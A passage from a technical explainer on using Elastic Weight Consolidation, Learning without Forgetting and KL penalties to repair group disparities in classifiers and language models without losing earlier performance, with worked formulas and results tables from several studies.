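Those samples represented the old data as a whole. A random sample of 500 photographs from the Waterbirds training set would include only about six waterbirds on land, so a developer who cares about a small group should sample it separately.

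### Why confident predictions get weak protection

The gradient of the loss with respect to a label's logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. A well-fitted model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, so these gradients are close to zero, and squaring makes them even smaller. If the probability is 0.99, the squared gradient for the correct label is 0.0001.

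A low Fisher value is partly justified, because a tiny change in the weights barely affects a confident prediction. But a repair can make larger changes. Lowering a predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.5 shrinks the gap between the two logits by 4.6, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.64. EWC's quadratic approximation gives 0.10 with the exact Fisher value and 0.001 with the true-label value, so the penalty for ruining a confident, correct prediction can be hundreds of times too small.

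Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation*, report an extreme case in which EWC had no visible effect with λ anywhere from 1 to 10,000. It began to help at 100,000 and worked best at 10 million. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, first on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and then on FEVER, where the task is to check claims against evidence. Of the nonzero Fisher values, 85.9% were below 10⁻¹⁰. They estimated these values from 1% of the MNLI examples, and using anything from 0.1% to 10% made no significant difference.

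They proposed two ways to rescale the penalty. Writing A for the sum of F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)² over all weights, ordinary EWC adds λA/2 to the loss. Their square-root version adds λ√A instead, with a tiny constant inside the root to keep its derivative finite. Their absolute version replaces both squares with absolute values:

$$\lambda \sum_i g_i \, |\theta_i - \theta_i^*|$$

Here g_i is the average absolute gradient for weight i. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

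| Training | λ | MNLI (old) | FEVER (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | – | 83.9 | 67.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning on FEVER | – | 74.9 | 88.2 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.01 | 75.9 | 88.0 |
| EWC | 10,000,000 | 79.3 | 86.3 |
| Square-root version | 1,000 | 78.7 | 86.8 |
| Absolute version | 1 | 78.7 | 87.2 |
| Retraining on both datasets | – | 83.9 | 87.8 |

The rescaled versions bring λ into a range that people are likely to try, but they don't clearly protect the old performance better. The square-root version ranks possible weight settings by the same quantity A, so there was no reason to expect it to protect performance better. EWC recovered about half of the lost MNLI accuracy, while retraining on both datasets recovered all of it. On another pair of datasets, EWC raised accuracy on the old dataset from 76.0% to only 76.5%, compared with 84.0% for retraining.

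The uniform penalty's poor result suggests that even these tiny Fisher values contained useful information. If every value is a million times too small, multiplying λ by a million fixes the problem. But changing λ can't correct errors that vary from weight to weight. Confident predictions also cause these errors, because examples the model predicts confidently count for much less than difficult ones.

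### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, try to fix this unevenness with EWC-DR. It reverses the sign of every logit when computing the importance values, but still uses the true label. A correct label that had a probability near 1 now has one near 0, so its gradient is large. The model's predictions don't change.

With two labels, reversing the logits swaps their probabilities. The photograph with 0.9 on the correct label now contributes 0.81 instead of 0.01, and if the model had put only 0.1 on that label, it would contribute 0.01 instead of 0.81. EWC-DR therefore gives the most protection to what the model gets confidently right and the least to its confident mistakes, which is attractive for a repair. However, the resulting values are no longer Fisher information, so the Bayesian derivation doesn't justify them,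 and Liu and Chang didn't test the method on group disparities.

The main tests of EWC-DR added new classes to an image classifier without keeping any old images. In one, the network learned 50 classes and then five batches of ten. Final accuracy over all 100 classes was 11.4% with EWC and 66.2% with EWC-DR. In another test, a model learned four tasks involving images and text. Its accuracy on the second task fell from about 73% to 52% with EWC but only to 67% with EWC-DR, and both versions learned the last task equally well.

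These gains probably overstate the benefit of reversing the logits. A classifier that could recognize only its last ten classes would score at most 10%, so the EWC baseline had retained almost nothing from earlier classes, which is consistent with a penalty that was far too weak. Liu and Chang built their image experiments on PyCIL, whose standard EWC code uses the batched estimate. They took the settings for the four-task experiment from an earlier benchmark. EWC-DR's larger values may therefore have helped partly by strengthening the whole penalty, which a larger λ could also do.

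An independent test was less favourable to EWC-DR. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained a small Llama language model to translate into English and measured how much general ability it kept. The original model averaged 44.9 on general benchmarks. After training on Arabic, EWC and EWC-DR at their best settings averaged 44.0 and 44.1, but EWC-DR translated worse (80.9 against 83.3 on COMET, an automatic quality score). After training on Amharic, EWC scored 42.4 on the general benchmarks, while EWC-DR scored 38.6, the same as plain fine-tuning. Scholz and colleagues dropped EWC-DR from their later experiments.

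### Why published penalty strengths differ so much

When the new loss and the Fisher values are both averages over examples, the Bayesian derivation gives λ = N_old/N_new. For a model trained on 100,000 examples and repaired with 700, λ is about 143. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, repaired a system trained on 17.5 million sentence pairs with 388 sentences, for which the formula gives about 45,000.

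This value is only a reference point. It approximates training on the old and new data combined, with every example counting equally, an objective that often let the large groups dominate originally. If the approximation were accurate, a developer who wants the corrective examples to count for more would need a smaller λ than the formula implies.

The values researchers use span nine orders of magnitude. *Domain adaptation strategies for cancer-independent detection of lymph node metastases* (2022) used 0.01 for a network that examines tissue images. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried values from 12 to 175 for agents learning by trial and error, and found that 25 worked best. Scholz and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for language models, and Kruengkrai and Yamagishi used 100,000 to 10 million.

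Much of this variation can come from bookkeeping. To get the same penalty as a program that averages everything and uses exact Fisher values, a developer with 100,000 old and 700 corrective examples would need to change λ as follows:

- If the program sums the Fisher values over the old examples, divide λ by 100,000.
- If it sums the loss over the corrective examples, multiply λ by 700.
- If it squares the average gradients of batches of 128, multiply λ by up to about 128.
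- If it uses the most likely of two labels and the model is typically 99% confident, multiply λ by about 99.
- If it leaves out the factor of ½, as Saunders and Byrne do, halve λ.

Whether the loss and Fisher values are summed or averaged doesn't obviously explain the λ of 10 million. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's formulas average both, and their datasets have 383,702 and 178,059 examples, so the Bayesian λ is only about 2.2. Overconfident predictions probably account for part of the difference. The quadratic approximation might also contribute, if it badly underestimates the damage done by changes as large as those made in fine-tuning. Scholz and colleagues may have needed a smaller λ because a language model's next-word predictions are often uncertain, which keeps its gradients from vanishing.

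A published λ is of little use without the code that produced the Fisher values. Dividing all the Fisher values by their mean removes differences in overall scale and makes λ easier to reuse, but a developer still has to try λ values over several orders of magnitude.

### Whose examples to use

In a group repair, the developer also has to decide which groups' examples to use in the estimate. The Fisher values for a whole dataset are an average of each group's values, weighted by the group's share of the examples. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds on land have a weight of 73% and waterbirds on water only about 22%. The old model does well on waterbirds on water, but they get much less protection than landbirds on land because there are fewer of them.

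If the estimate uses true labels, it may mostly reflect the model's mistakes on a minority group rather than the majority. Suppose the old model gives all 3,498 landbirds on land a probability of 0.99 for the correct label, and is 90% confident about each of the 56 waterbirds on land but wrong about half of them. If all these photographs affect a weight's logits equally, the landbirds account for 87% of that weight's estimated importance under the exact method. Under the true-label method, the waterbirds account for more than 98% of it, nearly all from the 28 mistakes. EWC would then most strongly protect the weights that the repair needs to change.

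Mansilla and colleagues avoid this by computing the Fisher values only on the advantaged groups. This protects those groups explicitly and keeps most of the old model's errors out of the estimate. Landbirds on land still outnumber waterbirds on water by more than three to one, so a developer who wants to protect both groups equally can compute the values for each group separately and take a plain average.

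Scholz and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters for language models too. When they trained a larger Llama model on Spanish translation without EWC, its general score fell from 66.8 to 55.8. With EWC, the score was 65.1 when the Fisher values came from 10,000 general instructions, but only 58.1 when they came from 1,600 specialised translation requests, such as asking for a formal tone. The smaller sample is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower score, because adding 800 general instructions to the 1,600 requests raised it to 63.3.

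However, choosing the right examples doesn't guarantee that EWC will preserve an ability. The model's score for following the specialised requests fell from 71.1 to 32.3 with plain fine-tuning, and it still fell to 34.8 with EWC, even when the Fisher values came from such requests. Scholz and colleagues suspect that translation training kept changing the weights these requests depend on, though they didn't measure this. All three of their EWC runs used λ = 1,000, so a stronger penalty might have helped. EWC could also fail to protect an advantaged group that closely resembles the corrective data.

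### If no old data remain

EWC doesn't need old data during the repair itself, but it needs Fisher values computed from that data. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) offers two options: compute them at the end of the old training, or keep a sample of old examples to compute them later. It adds that a developer with such a sample may do better by mixing it into the new training.

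An organisation that expects to delete its data can therefore save the Fisher values with the model, which means storing one extra number per weight. It should save a separate set for each group, because the groups can't be separated once their values have been averaged.

If nobody saved anything, the developer needs substitute inputs that resemble the old ones. Only the true-label method and EWC-DR need correct labels for these inputs, since the other methods take their labels from the old model. To protect particular groups, the developer must know which inputs belong to them. Scholz and colleagues took their general instructions from a public collection rather than from Llama's training data, and these instructions still prevented most of the loss in general ability.

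Without suitable substitutes, EWC can only use a uniform penalty, which helped little in Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's experiments. Learning without Forgetting may then be the better choice, because it needs only the corrective inputs.

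## How Learning without Forgetting works

LwF needs no old data because it uses the old model's outputs on the new examples as the record of what to preserve. The weights can change by any amount as long as those outputs stay roughly the same.

This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another. People often use distillation to copy a large network into a smaller one. In LwF, both models are versions of the same network, one from before the new training and one from after it.

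### The procedure

In the setting that Li and Hoiem studied, the old task (such as naming scenes) and the new one (such as naming birds) share most of the network, but each has its own output layer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the old network on every new image and record the probabilities it gives to the old labels. For a photograph of a heron, these might be 0.7 for "swamp" and 0.2 for "river".
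2. Add an output layer for the new labels, with random weights.
3. Warm up this layer by training it alone until it stops improving, with every other weight frozen.
4. Train all the weights together, on the correct new labels and the recorded old outputs at once.

The warm-up helps because a random output layer makes large errors at first, and the gradients from those errors would disturb the shared layers. Li and Hoiem tested this by teaching bird recognition to a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. After plain fine-tuning, the network's ImageNet accuracy was 50.9% with the warm-up and 42.5% without it. The warm-up made much less difference with LwF, where accuracy was 54.7% with it and 53.5% without it.

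A developer repairing a model normally skips steps 2 and 3, because the labels stay the same and the old output layer still works. They record the old outputs and then train the model.

LwF is only slightly slower than plain fine-tuning. For the bird classifier, the record of the old model's outputs is two numbers per photograph. The record for a language model would be much larger, because the model gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) at every position in a text. Developers therefore usually keep a frozen copy of the old model and run it alongside the new one. A frozen copy is also simplest if the training program alters images at random, since the old outputs have to match the altered images.

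### The loss and the temperature

For each example, LwF adds a distillation loss to the ordinary loss on the correct label:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = -\sum_k q'_k \log p'_k$$

The sum runs over the old labels. The q′ values come from the old model's recorded probabilities and the p′ values from the current model's. Li and Hoiem set λ to 1 in most of their experiments. The prime means that the method has flattened the probabilities with a temperature T:

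$$q'_k = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

It flattens the current model's probabilities in the same way. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have square roots of 0.949 and 0.316, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling.

Flattening gives more weight to the small probabilities, which show which classes the old model treats as similar. Suppose the old model gives a photograph 0.90 for "forest", 0.09 for "swamp" and 0.01 for "office". At temperature 2, these become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the distillation loss depends more on whether the new model still rates "swamp" above "office".

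Li and Hoiem chose T = 2 by trying several values. They also tried three other ways of comparing the old and new outputs, including ordinary cross-entropy without a temperature. The flattened version was only slightly better, so how the developer measures similarity matters much less than keeping the outputs similar.

Temperature does affect how strong a given λ is, though. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to each logit has size |p′ − q′|/T. With two labels, if the old model gave one a probability of 0.9 and the current model gives it 0.5, the gradient's size is 0.4 at T = 1 but only 0.125 at T = 2. Many programs multiply the distillation loss by T² to compensate, which raises the second figure to 0.5. Li and Hoiem's formula doesn't include this factor, so a developer who copies a λ from elsewhere should check whether it was chosen with the factor included.

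The distillation loss is a cross-entropy, and it differs from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence only by a constant:

$$-\sum_k q'_k \log p'_k = \mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, p') - \sum_k q'_k \log q'_k$$

The last term depends only on the old model, which doesn't change, so the two losses have identical gradients. The KL version is easier to interpret because it is zero when the outputs match. The cross-entropy, for example, can't go below 0.56 when the old outputs are 0.75 and 0.25.

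EWC's penalty approximates the same divergence, at temperature 1, on the retention data. LwF calculates it exactly, but only on the corrective data, so it does not penalize changes in the model's outputs on any other input.

### The original experiments

In 2016, Li and Hoiem tested LwF mainly on AlexNet, an image network from 2012. They started with networks trained on ImageNet or Places365, a set of about 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and added one new task. They compared LwF with plain fine-tuning and with joint training, which uses the old and new data together. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy on the old task each method lost, averaged over three runs.

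| Old task → new task | Plain fine-tuning | LwF | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → common objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet → indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet → bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Places365 → bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet → handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

On the four photographic tasks, LwF prevented between 53% and 63% of the old-task accuracy loss caused by plain fine-tuning. Its score on the new task was within a point of plain fine-tuning's in every row and higher in three. Freezing the shared layers kept all the old accuracy, but the Places365 network then reached only 22.5% on birds, compared with 34.8% with LwF.

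These results may understate how much LwF can retain, because Li and Hoiem chose how long to train based only on the new task and fixed λ at 1 instead of tuning it for retention. But joint training's lead over LwF was much bigger on VGG, a larger network. When VGG learned the bird species, its ImageNet accuracy fell by 18.1 points with plain fine-tuning, 8.2 with LwF and 0.2 with joint training. These experiments give no reason to leave out the old data when they are available.

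Li and Hoiem also cut the bird training set to 30%, 10% and 3% of its size, which is a useful test because repairs often have little corrective data. Even with 3%, or about 180 photographs, LwF did better than plain fine-tuning on both the old and the new task, although the differences shrank.

Li and Hoiem also compared LwF with a uniform weight penalty. Over a range of penalty strengths on two pairs of tasks, the uniform penalty gave results between those of freezing the shared layers and plain fine-tuning, and LwF gave a better trade-off. Their explanation is that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. That is a fair argument against a uniform penalty, but a weaker one against EWC, whose Fisher values take that effect into account. Li and Hoiem didn't test EWC.

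### Protection only where there are inputs

LwF did worst when the new task was recognizing handwritten digits. The old network's 57.1% accuracy on ImageNet fell to 47.0% with plain fine-tuning and 49.8% with LwF, so LwF prevented only 28% of the loss. Joint training kept ImageNet accuracy at 57.0% and, like the other two methods, reached 99.3% on the digits, so a single network could do both tasks well.

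Li and Hoiem expected this failure. During training, LwF's distillation loss compares the old and new outputs only on images of digits, so a network can keep giving a handwritten 7 the same ImageNet probabilities while its outputs for dogs and lorries drift. How well the loss preserves outputs on other images depends on how similarly the network processes those images and the digits.

The problem can arise in a repair too, even though the corrective data look much like the rest. Suppose a developer repairs the bird classifier using only photographs of waterbirds on land. The label loss rewards the answer "waterbird", so a network could fit these photographs perfectly by giving that answer for every bird on land. Accuracy is most at risk on landbirds on land, but the corrective data include no such photographs, so LwF doesn't compare the old and new models' outputs on them. It only pulls the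 outputs for waterbirds back towards the old model's wrong answer.

The remedy is to compute the distillation loss on other inputs as well. Li and Hoiem suggested keeping a set of unlabelled images to represent the old tasks. The images don't need labels because the old model provides the targets. For the bird classifier, they should include plenty of landbirds on land.

Once a developer has retention data, LwF no longer works from the corrective inputs alone, so it loses part of its main advantage over other methods. If those data have labels, the developer can simply add them to the training set. Distillation then needs to offer some benefit over training on ordinary labels, which don't repeat the old model's mistakes.

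Another group independently developed almost the same method, called A-LTM, but concluded, contrary to Li and Hoiem, that maintaining the old performance requires the old data. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. The A-LTM experiments started from small datasets and added large ones, while theirs did the reverse. A typical repair is closer to Li and Hoiem's experiments in this respect, but it differs from both in having a single output layer.

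### How distillation preserves errors

In Li and Hoiem's experiments, the label loss acts on the new output layer and the distillation loss on the old one, so the two can conflict only through the weights they share. In a repair, both losses act on the same probabilities. On any example that the old model gets wrong, the label loss pushes the model toward the correct label, while the distillation loss pushes it toward the old model's wrong answer.

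Take one photograph from a disadvantaged group and suppose that the old model gives its true class a probability of q. Write p for the repaired model's probability. With two classes and a temperature of 1, the loss on this photograph is

$$-\log p \; - \; \lambda \left[ \, q \log p + (1 - q) \log (1 - p) \, \right]$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens at

$$p = \frac{1 + \lambda q}{1 + \lambda}$$

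This is a weighted average of the correct label's probability, 1, with weight 1, and the old model's probability, q, with weight λ. If q is 0.2, the best value of p is 0.6 when λ = 1, so the repaired model classifies the photograph correctly. When λ = 3, the best value is 0.4, so the photograph is still misclassified even if training succeeds completely. The prediction changes at p = 0.5, where λ = 1/(1 − 2q), or about 1.67 here.

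The table gives the same calculation for milder and more confident mistakes.

| Old probability of the true class | New probability, λ = 1 | New probability, λ = 3 | λ above which the error stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 1.02 |

Learning without Forgetting has the most trouble correcting confident mistakes, which are probably common in a group where the model relies on a shortcut that gives wrong answers. At λ = 1, every mistake can in principle be corrected, but some only barely. If a developer raises λ to protect the advantaged groups, the most confident mistakes are the first that can no longer be corrected, while milder ones still improve. EWC has nearly the opposite weakness, because its exact Fisher values give confident predictions little protection, whether they are right or wrong.

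With more than two classes, the error remains if λ is greater than 1 divided by the gap between the old model's probabilities for the class it predicts and for the true class. For two classes and q = 0.2, increasing the temperature to T = 2 raises the limit on λ from 1.67 to 6, because the distillation loss has a weaker effect. If the program multiplies the distillation loss by T², the limit is 1.5.

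The calculation assumes that the network can set the probability for each photograph independently. In a real network, the other training examples also affect each prediction, and may push it past 0.5 or keep it from getting there. Even so, applying LwF to every corrective example makes part of the training objective work directly against the repair.

One fix is to copy the old model only where it is right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) proposed this for software updates in *Positive-Congruent Training*, to reduce "negative flips", examples that the old model classifies correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Negative flips are common even when overall accuracy doesn't change. Two networks they trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the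 other would add errors on about 5% of the images and correct errors on another 5%.

Their method, focal distillation, multiplies each example's distillation loss by

$$\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the old model is right}]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the old model classifies the example correctly and 0 otherwise. Setting β to zero gives ordinary distillation. Setting α to zero switches off distillation on examples the old model misclassifies, so the label loss can correct those errors without distillation counteracting it.

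On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as the first. Negative flips fell from 6.4% of test images without protection to 2.4% with the better version of focal distillation, while the error rate hardly changed (30.3% and 30.5%). On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, negative flips fell from 7.8% to 2.7%, and the error rate rose from 41.1% to 41.8%. Simply giving more weight to the labels of images that the old model got right helped a little on ImageNet and made things worse on iNaturalist.

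These figures compare focal distillation with no distillation, so they can't show how much the filter itself contributed. The networks also started from random weights instead of the old ones. The calculation above is a stronger reason to use the filter in a repair than this experiment is.

The filter can't help if the corrective data consist entirely of the old model's mistakes. With α at zero, it would remove every example from the distillation loss and leave plain fine-tuning. The developer would need labelled examples from elsewhere that the old model classifies correctly. The developer could also choose the distillation examples by group, as Mansilla and colleagues do when they distil only on the advantaged groups.

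Distilling on correct examples has one advantage over EWC when the old model relies on a shortcut. EWC tends to protect the weights that carry the background signal, whereas LwF requires only that the old answers stay the same. A network that stops using the background and recognises the bird itself can give landbirds on land the same 0.99 as before, with zero distillation loss. The corrective data still have to make the network switch to the bird, because the distillation loss doesn't.

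### LwF on newer networks

By 2021, many researchers considered LwF a weak baseline that worked for two tasks but not for long sequences. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, argued that its poor results were mainly due to the networks people had used to test it. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each and trained on them in turn. The table gives the average accuracy over all 20 tasks after training on the last one.

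| Method and network | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LwF, AlexNet-style network with dropout | 31.3 |
| LwF, same network without dropout | 75.5 |
| LwF, wide residual network | 79.4 |
| LwF, wide residual network, altered images | 86.6 |
| EWC, AlexNet-style network with dropout | 74.0 |
| EWC, same network, altered images | 75.2 |
| Joint training, wide residual network, altered images | 93.2 |

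Dropout made the biggest difference. Oren and Wolf suggest that switching off random units means the distillation loss acts on a random part of the network at each step, regardless of which weights matter to the old tasks. Li and Hoiem also trained with dropout and still found that LwF helped, but they never added more than a few tasks. A developer using LwF should at least try it without dropout.

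Randomly mirroring the training images, shifting them slightly and changing their colours raised LwF's accuracy by another 7 points and more than halved its forgetting. This fits the earlier point about inputs, because the altered images give LwF a wider range of inputs on which to compare outputs. The technique is also easy to try when there is little corrective data.

Most of LwF's 11-point lead over EWC came from being able to use a better network. EWC did badly on the wide residual network, so Oren and Wolf reported its results on the older AlexNet-style one. When both methods used AlexNet-style networks and unaltered images, EWC scored 74.0% and LwF without dropout scored 75.5%. With the same classes divided into five tasks, EWC led by 58.6% to 56.6%. LwF's ability to work with the better network is still useful, since a repair has to work with whatever network the old model has.

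Neither result transfers directly to repairs. Each task had its own output layer, and the network was given the correct one to use at test time, so the label and distillation losses never acted on the same probabilities. All the tasks also used photographs from one collection, which suits LwF. Oren and Wolf note that if the inputs are very dissimilar, the distillation loss no longer forces the network to do well on the earlier tasks.

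### The KL penalty in language models

Developers of language models use the same idea under a different name. They keep a frozen copy of the model and penalize the KL divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and those of the model in training. A language model has one output layer for all tasks, so the label loss and the penalty compete for the same probabilities, as they do in a repair.

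*How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Hoiem's group, applied LwF to a model that answers questions about images. The researchers taught the model five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks, and tracked its average score on eight general benchmarks. They trained only the feed-forward layers, which make up much of the network. The average score fell from 76.4 to 72.8 with plain fine-tuning but only to 75.9 with LwF, even though LwF compared outputs only on the new training examples.

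The protection was clearest in the middle of the sequence. After plain fine-tuning on counting, the model's accuracy on medical questions, which it hadn't yet trained on, dropped from about 36% to 17%. With LwF it was 35%. Zhu and colleagues found that the model could still recognise what was in an image but had become too biased towards answering with numbers. It wrote captions such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". A bias like this affects the output on nearly every input, which may be why keeping the outputs stable on a narrow set of examples protected so many of the model's other abilities.

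LwF also reduced learning of new skills. Right after training on each skill, accuracy was 67.8% on clocks and 67.6% on counting, compared with 74.0% and 71.5% for plain fine-tuning. The final average over all five skills was only one point lower (71.0 against 72.0), because the model forgot less with LwF. But training just part of the feed-forward layers, with no penalty, gave better final scores than LwF on both the five skills (73.4) and the general benchmarks (76.2).

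In another experiment, *A Deafening Silence* trained a small Qwen model on Korean text and penalised KL divergence from the original model on that same text. The penalty reduced forgetting only by making the model learn less from the Korean text. The weighted-average formula predicts this kind of conflict, because a larger λ pulls the new probabilities closer to the old ones.

A weak enough penalty can avoid this. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the model forgot almost nothing but learned somewhat less. With a coefficient of 0.001, it learned slightly more than with standard fine-tuning and still forgot much less. Adding general text that approximated the original training data let the model learn as much as with standard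 fine-tuning, with less than a seventh of the forgetting on average.

These coefficients are far below the value of 1 that Li and Hoiem use. If the old model gives the correct token almost no probability, the formula limits the new model's probability for that token to about 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.99 at λ = 0.01 and 0.999 at λ = 0.001. A small coefficient therefore allows large corrections on the training examples.

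It is less clear how well a KL penalty on new data protects performance on other inputs. The most encouraging evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (2025), which found that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and the original, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model had forgotten. In a small experiment with images, this held both for training on fixed answers and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

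*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) checked this on two larger language models. On one dataset, divergence was moderately correlated with forgetting. On a set of biomedical questions, more divergence often went with less forgetting. Both patterns are tentative because each comparison had only six models.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't prove that adding a penalty helps. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) treated the KL penalty in reinforcement learning as a form of LwF and tested training without it. The model's final accuracy over the sequence of tasks didn't fall, so the penalty wasn't the main reason for the low forgetting, though training became much less stable late in the sequence. Scholz and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty preserved less general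 ability than EWC during translation training. They point out that a penalty computed only on translation data doesn't constrain the model on other prompts.

With language models, as with images, a developer can compute the penalty on separate retention data. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) did this when teaching models an invented word, "blorked", from a small artificial dataset. At each weight update, the program drew 100 sentences from a pool of 10,000, two thirds from English Wikipedia and the rest from books, and penalised changes in the model's predictions on them. The penalty did not apply to the new sentences, so it did not discourage changes to the model's predictions about "blorked" in them.

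That study also measured the divergence in the opposite direction from LwF, as KL(new‖old) instead of KL(old‖new). The direction hardly matters for small changes but can matter for a correction. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the old model gives the right one a probability of 0.01 while the new model gives it 0.9. LwF's divergence is then 2.2, and the reversed one is 3.8. A developer who applies the penalty to corrective examples should therefore retune λ after switching between them.

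*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on its earlier data, and shows that a KL penalty on such data can preserve the old predictions while the model fits new data. If the earlier data are gone, a language model can generate text that approximates them, but an image classifier can't generate photographs in this way.

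## Repairing image classifiers that fail some groups

Most experiments with EWC and LwF add new tasks to a network. Bias Mitigation through Continual Learning (BM-CL) is the most direct test of whether they can help repair group disparities in image classifiers. Mansilla and colleagues combined each penalty with each of two standard repair losses and tested all four combinations on bird photographs, celebrity faces and chest X-rays.

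### The BM-CL procedure

BM-CL has four steps:

1. Train the network on the average loss for only a fraction of the planned epochs (passes through the training data). Mansilla and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 30%.
2. Measure each group's accuracy on validation data and take the plain mean. Groups above the mean count as advantaged and the rest as disadvantaged.
3. Prepare the LwF or EWC penalty, using only training examples from the advantaged groups.
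4. Fine-tune the network on the same training set to minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{repair}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

L_repair is a loss that favours groups with poor results. L_retain is either LwF's KL divergence, averaged over the advantaged examples, or EWC's quadratic penalty.

Restricting the penalty to advantaged groups avoids most of the conflict between copying the old model and correcting it. Some conflict remains because the old model also makes mistakes on those groups. On the chest X-rays, for example, a model trained the ordinary way gets 16% of cases wrong even in its best group.

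Splitting the groups at their mean accuracy can be crude. Ordinary training on CelebA reaches only 46.1% on blond men, which lowers the mean to 82.1%, so every other group would count as advantaged. On the X-rays, one group's accuracy is 75.2% and the mean is 75.5%. That group's accuracy varies by more than 2 points between runs, so it could fall above or below the mean.

BM-CL's first stage stops early because networks fit the advantaged groups faster than the others, so the model it protects is only partly trained. The results therefore don't show how well BM-CL would repair a finished model that is already in use. The "ordinary training" figures below come from a separate network trained until it stopped improving, so they don't show how much the repaired network lost relative to its own saved copy.

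BM-CL also uses the original training data throughout. The repair loss includes examples from the advantaged groups with their correct labels. This already helps protect performance on those groups, and EWC and LwF only add to that protection. The experiments therefore don't test repair without the original data. BM-CL needs a group label for every training example.

### The repair losses

Resampling draws examples from every group equally often. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. On average, training on these samples minimises the unweighted mean of the groups' losses.

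GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the largest group loss instead:

$$\min_\theta \, \max_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues introduced a practical way to do this in 2019. Their method keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it multiplies q_g by exp(η_q L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η_q is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes a gradient step with each group's loss weighted by q_g. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.1 and 1.1. With η_q = 0.01, their weights after 100 steps are 0.27 and 0.73.

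GroupDRO depends heavily on preventing the network from memorising its training data. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Much stronger weight decay raised this to 84.6%. A wider search over settings reached 91.4%, helped by an extra term, C/√n_g, that gives small groups more weight because the network generalises worse on them. Resampling reached 88.0% in a similar search.

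Mansilla and colleagues also compared BM-CL with *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), a method that doesn't use group labels for training. It trains one network briefly, collects the training examples that network gets wrong, and trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. On Waterbirds, the collected errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the errors, compared with 1.2% of the training set.

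Just Train Twice still needs group labels on some validation data. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) likewise found that group labels matter most for choosing between models. They also found that plain resampling or reweighting performed as well as more complicated methods, so resampling is a strong baseline.

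### Results on three datasets

Mansilla and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, in all their experiments. Each cell gives accuracy first for the group on which ordinary training was most accurate, then for the group on which it was least accurate. Both figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
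| Ordinary | 99.5 / 72.8 | 99.3 / 46.1 | 84.1 / 67.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 96.2 / 83.5 | 90.8 / 76.7 | 79.0 / 67.3 |
| Resampling | 94.9 / 85.5 | 92.9 / 80.1 | 81.0 / 72.7 |
| Resampling + LwF | 99.3 / 79.5 | 94.3 / 80.8 | 82.8 / 73.5 |
| Resampling + EWC | 99.3 / 78.5 | 93.6 / 82.2 | 81.5 / 72.8 |
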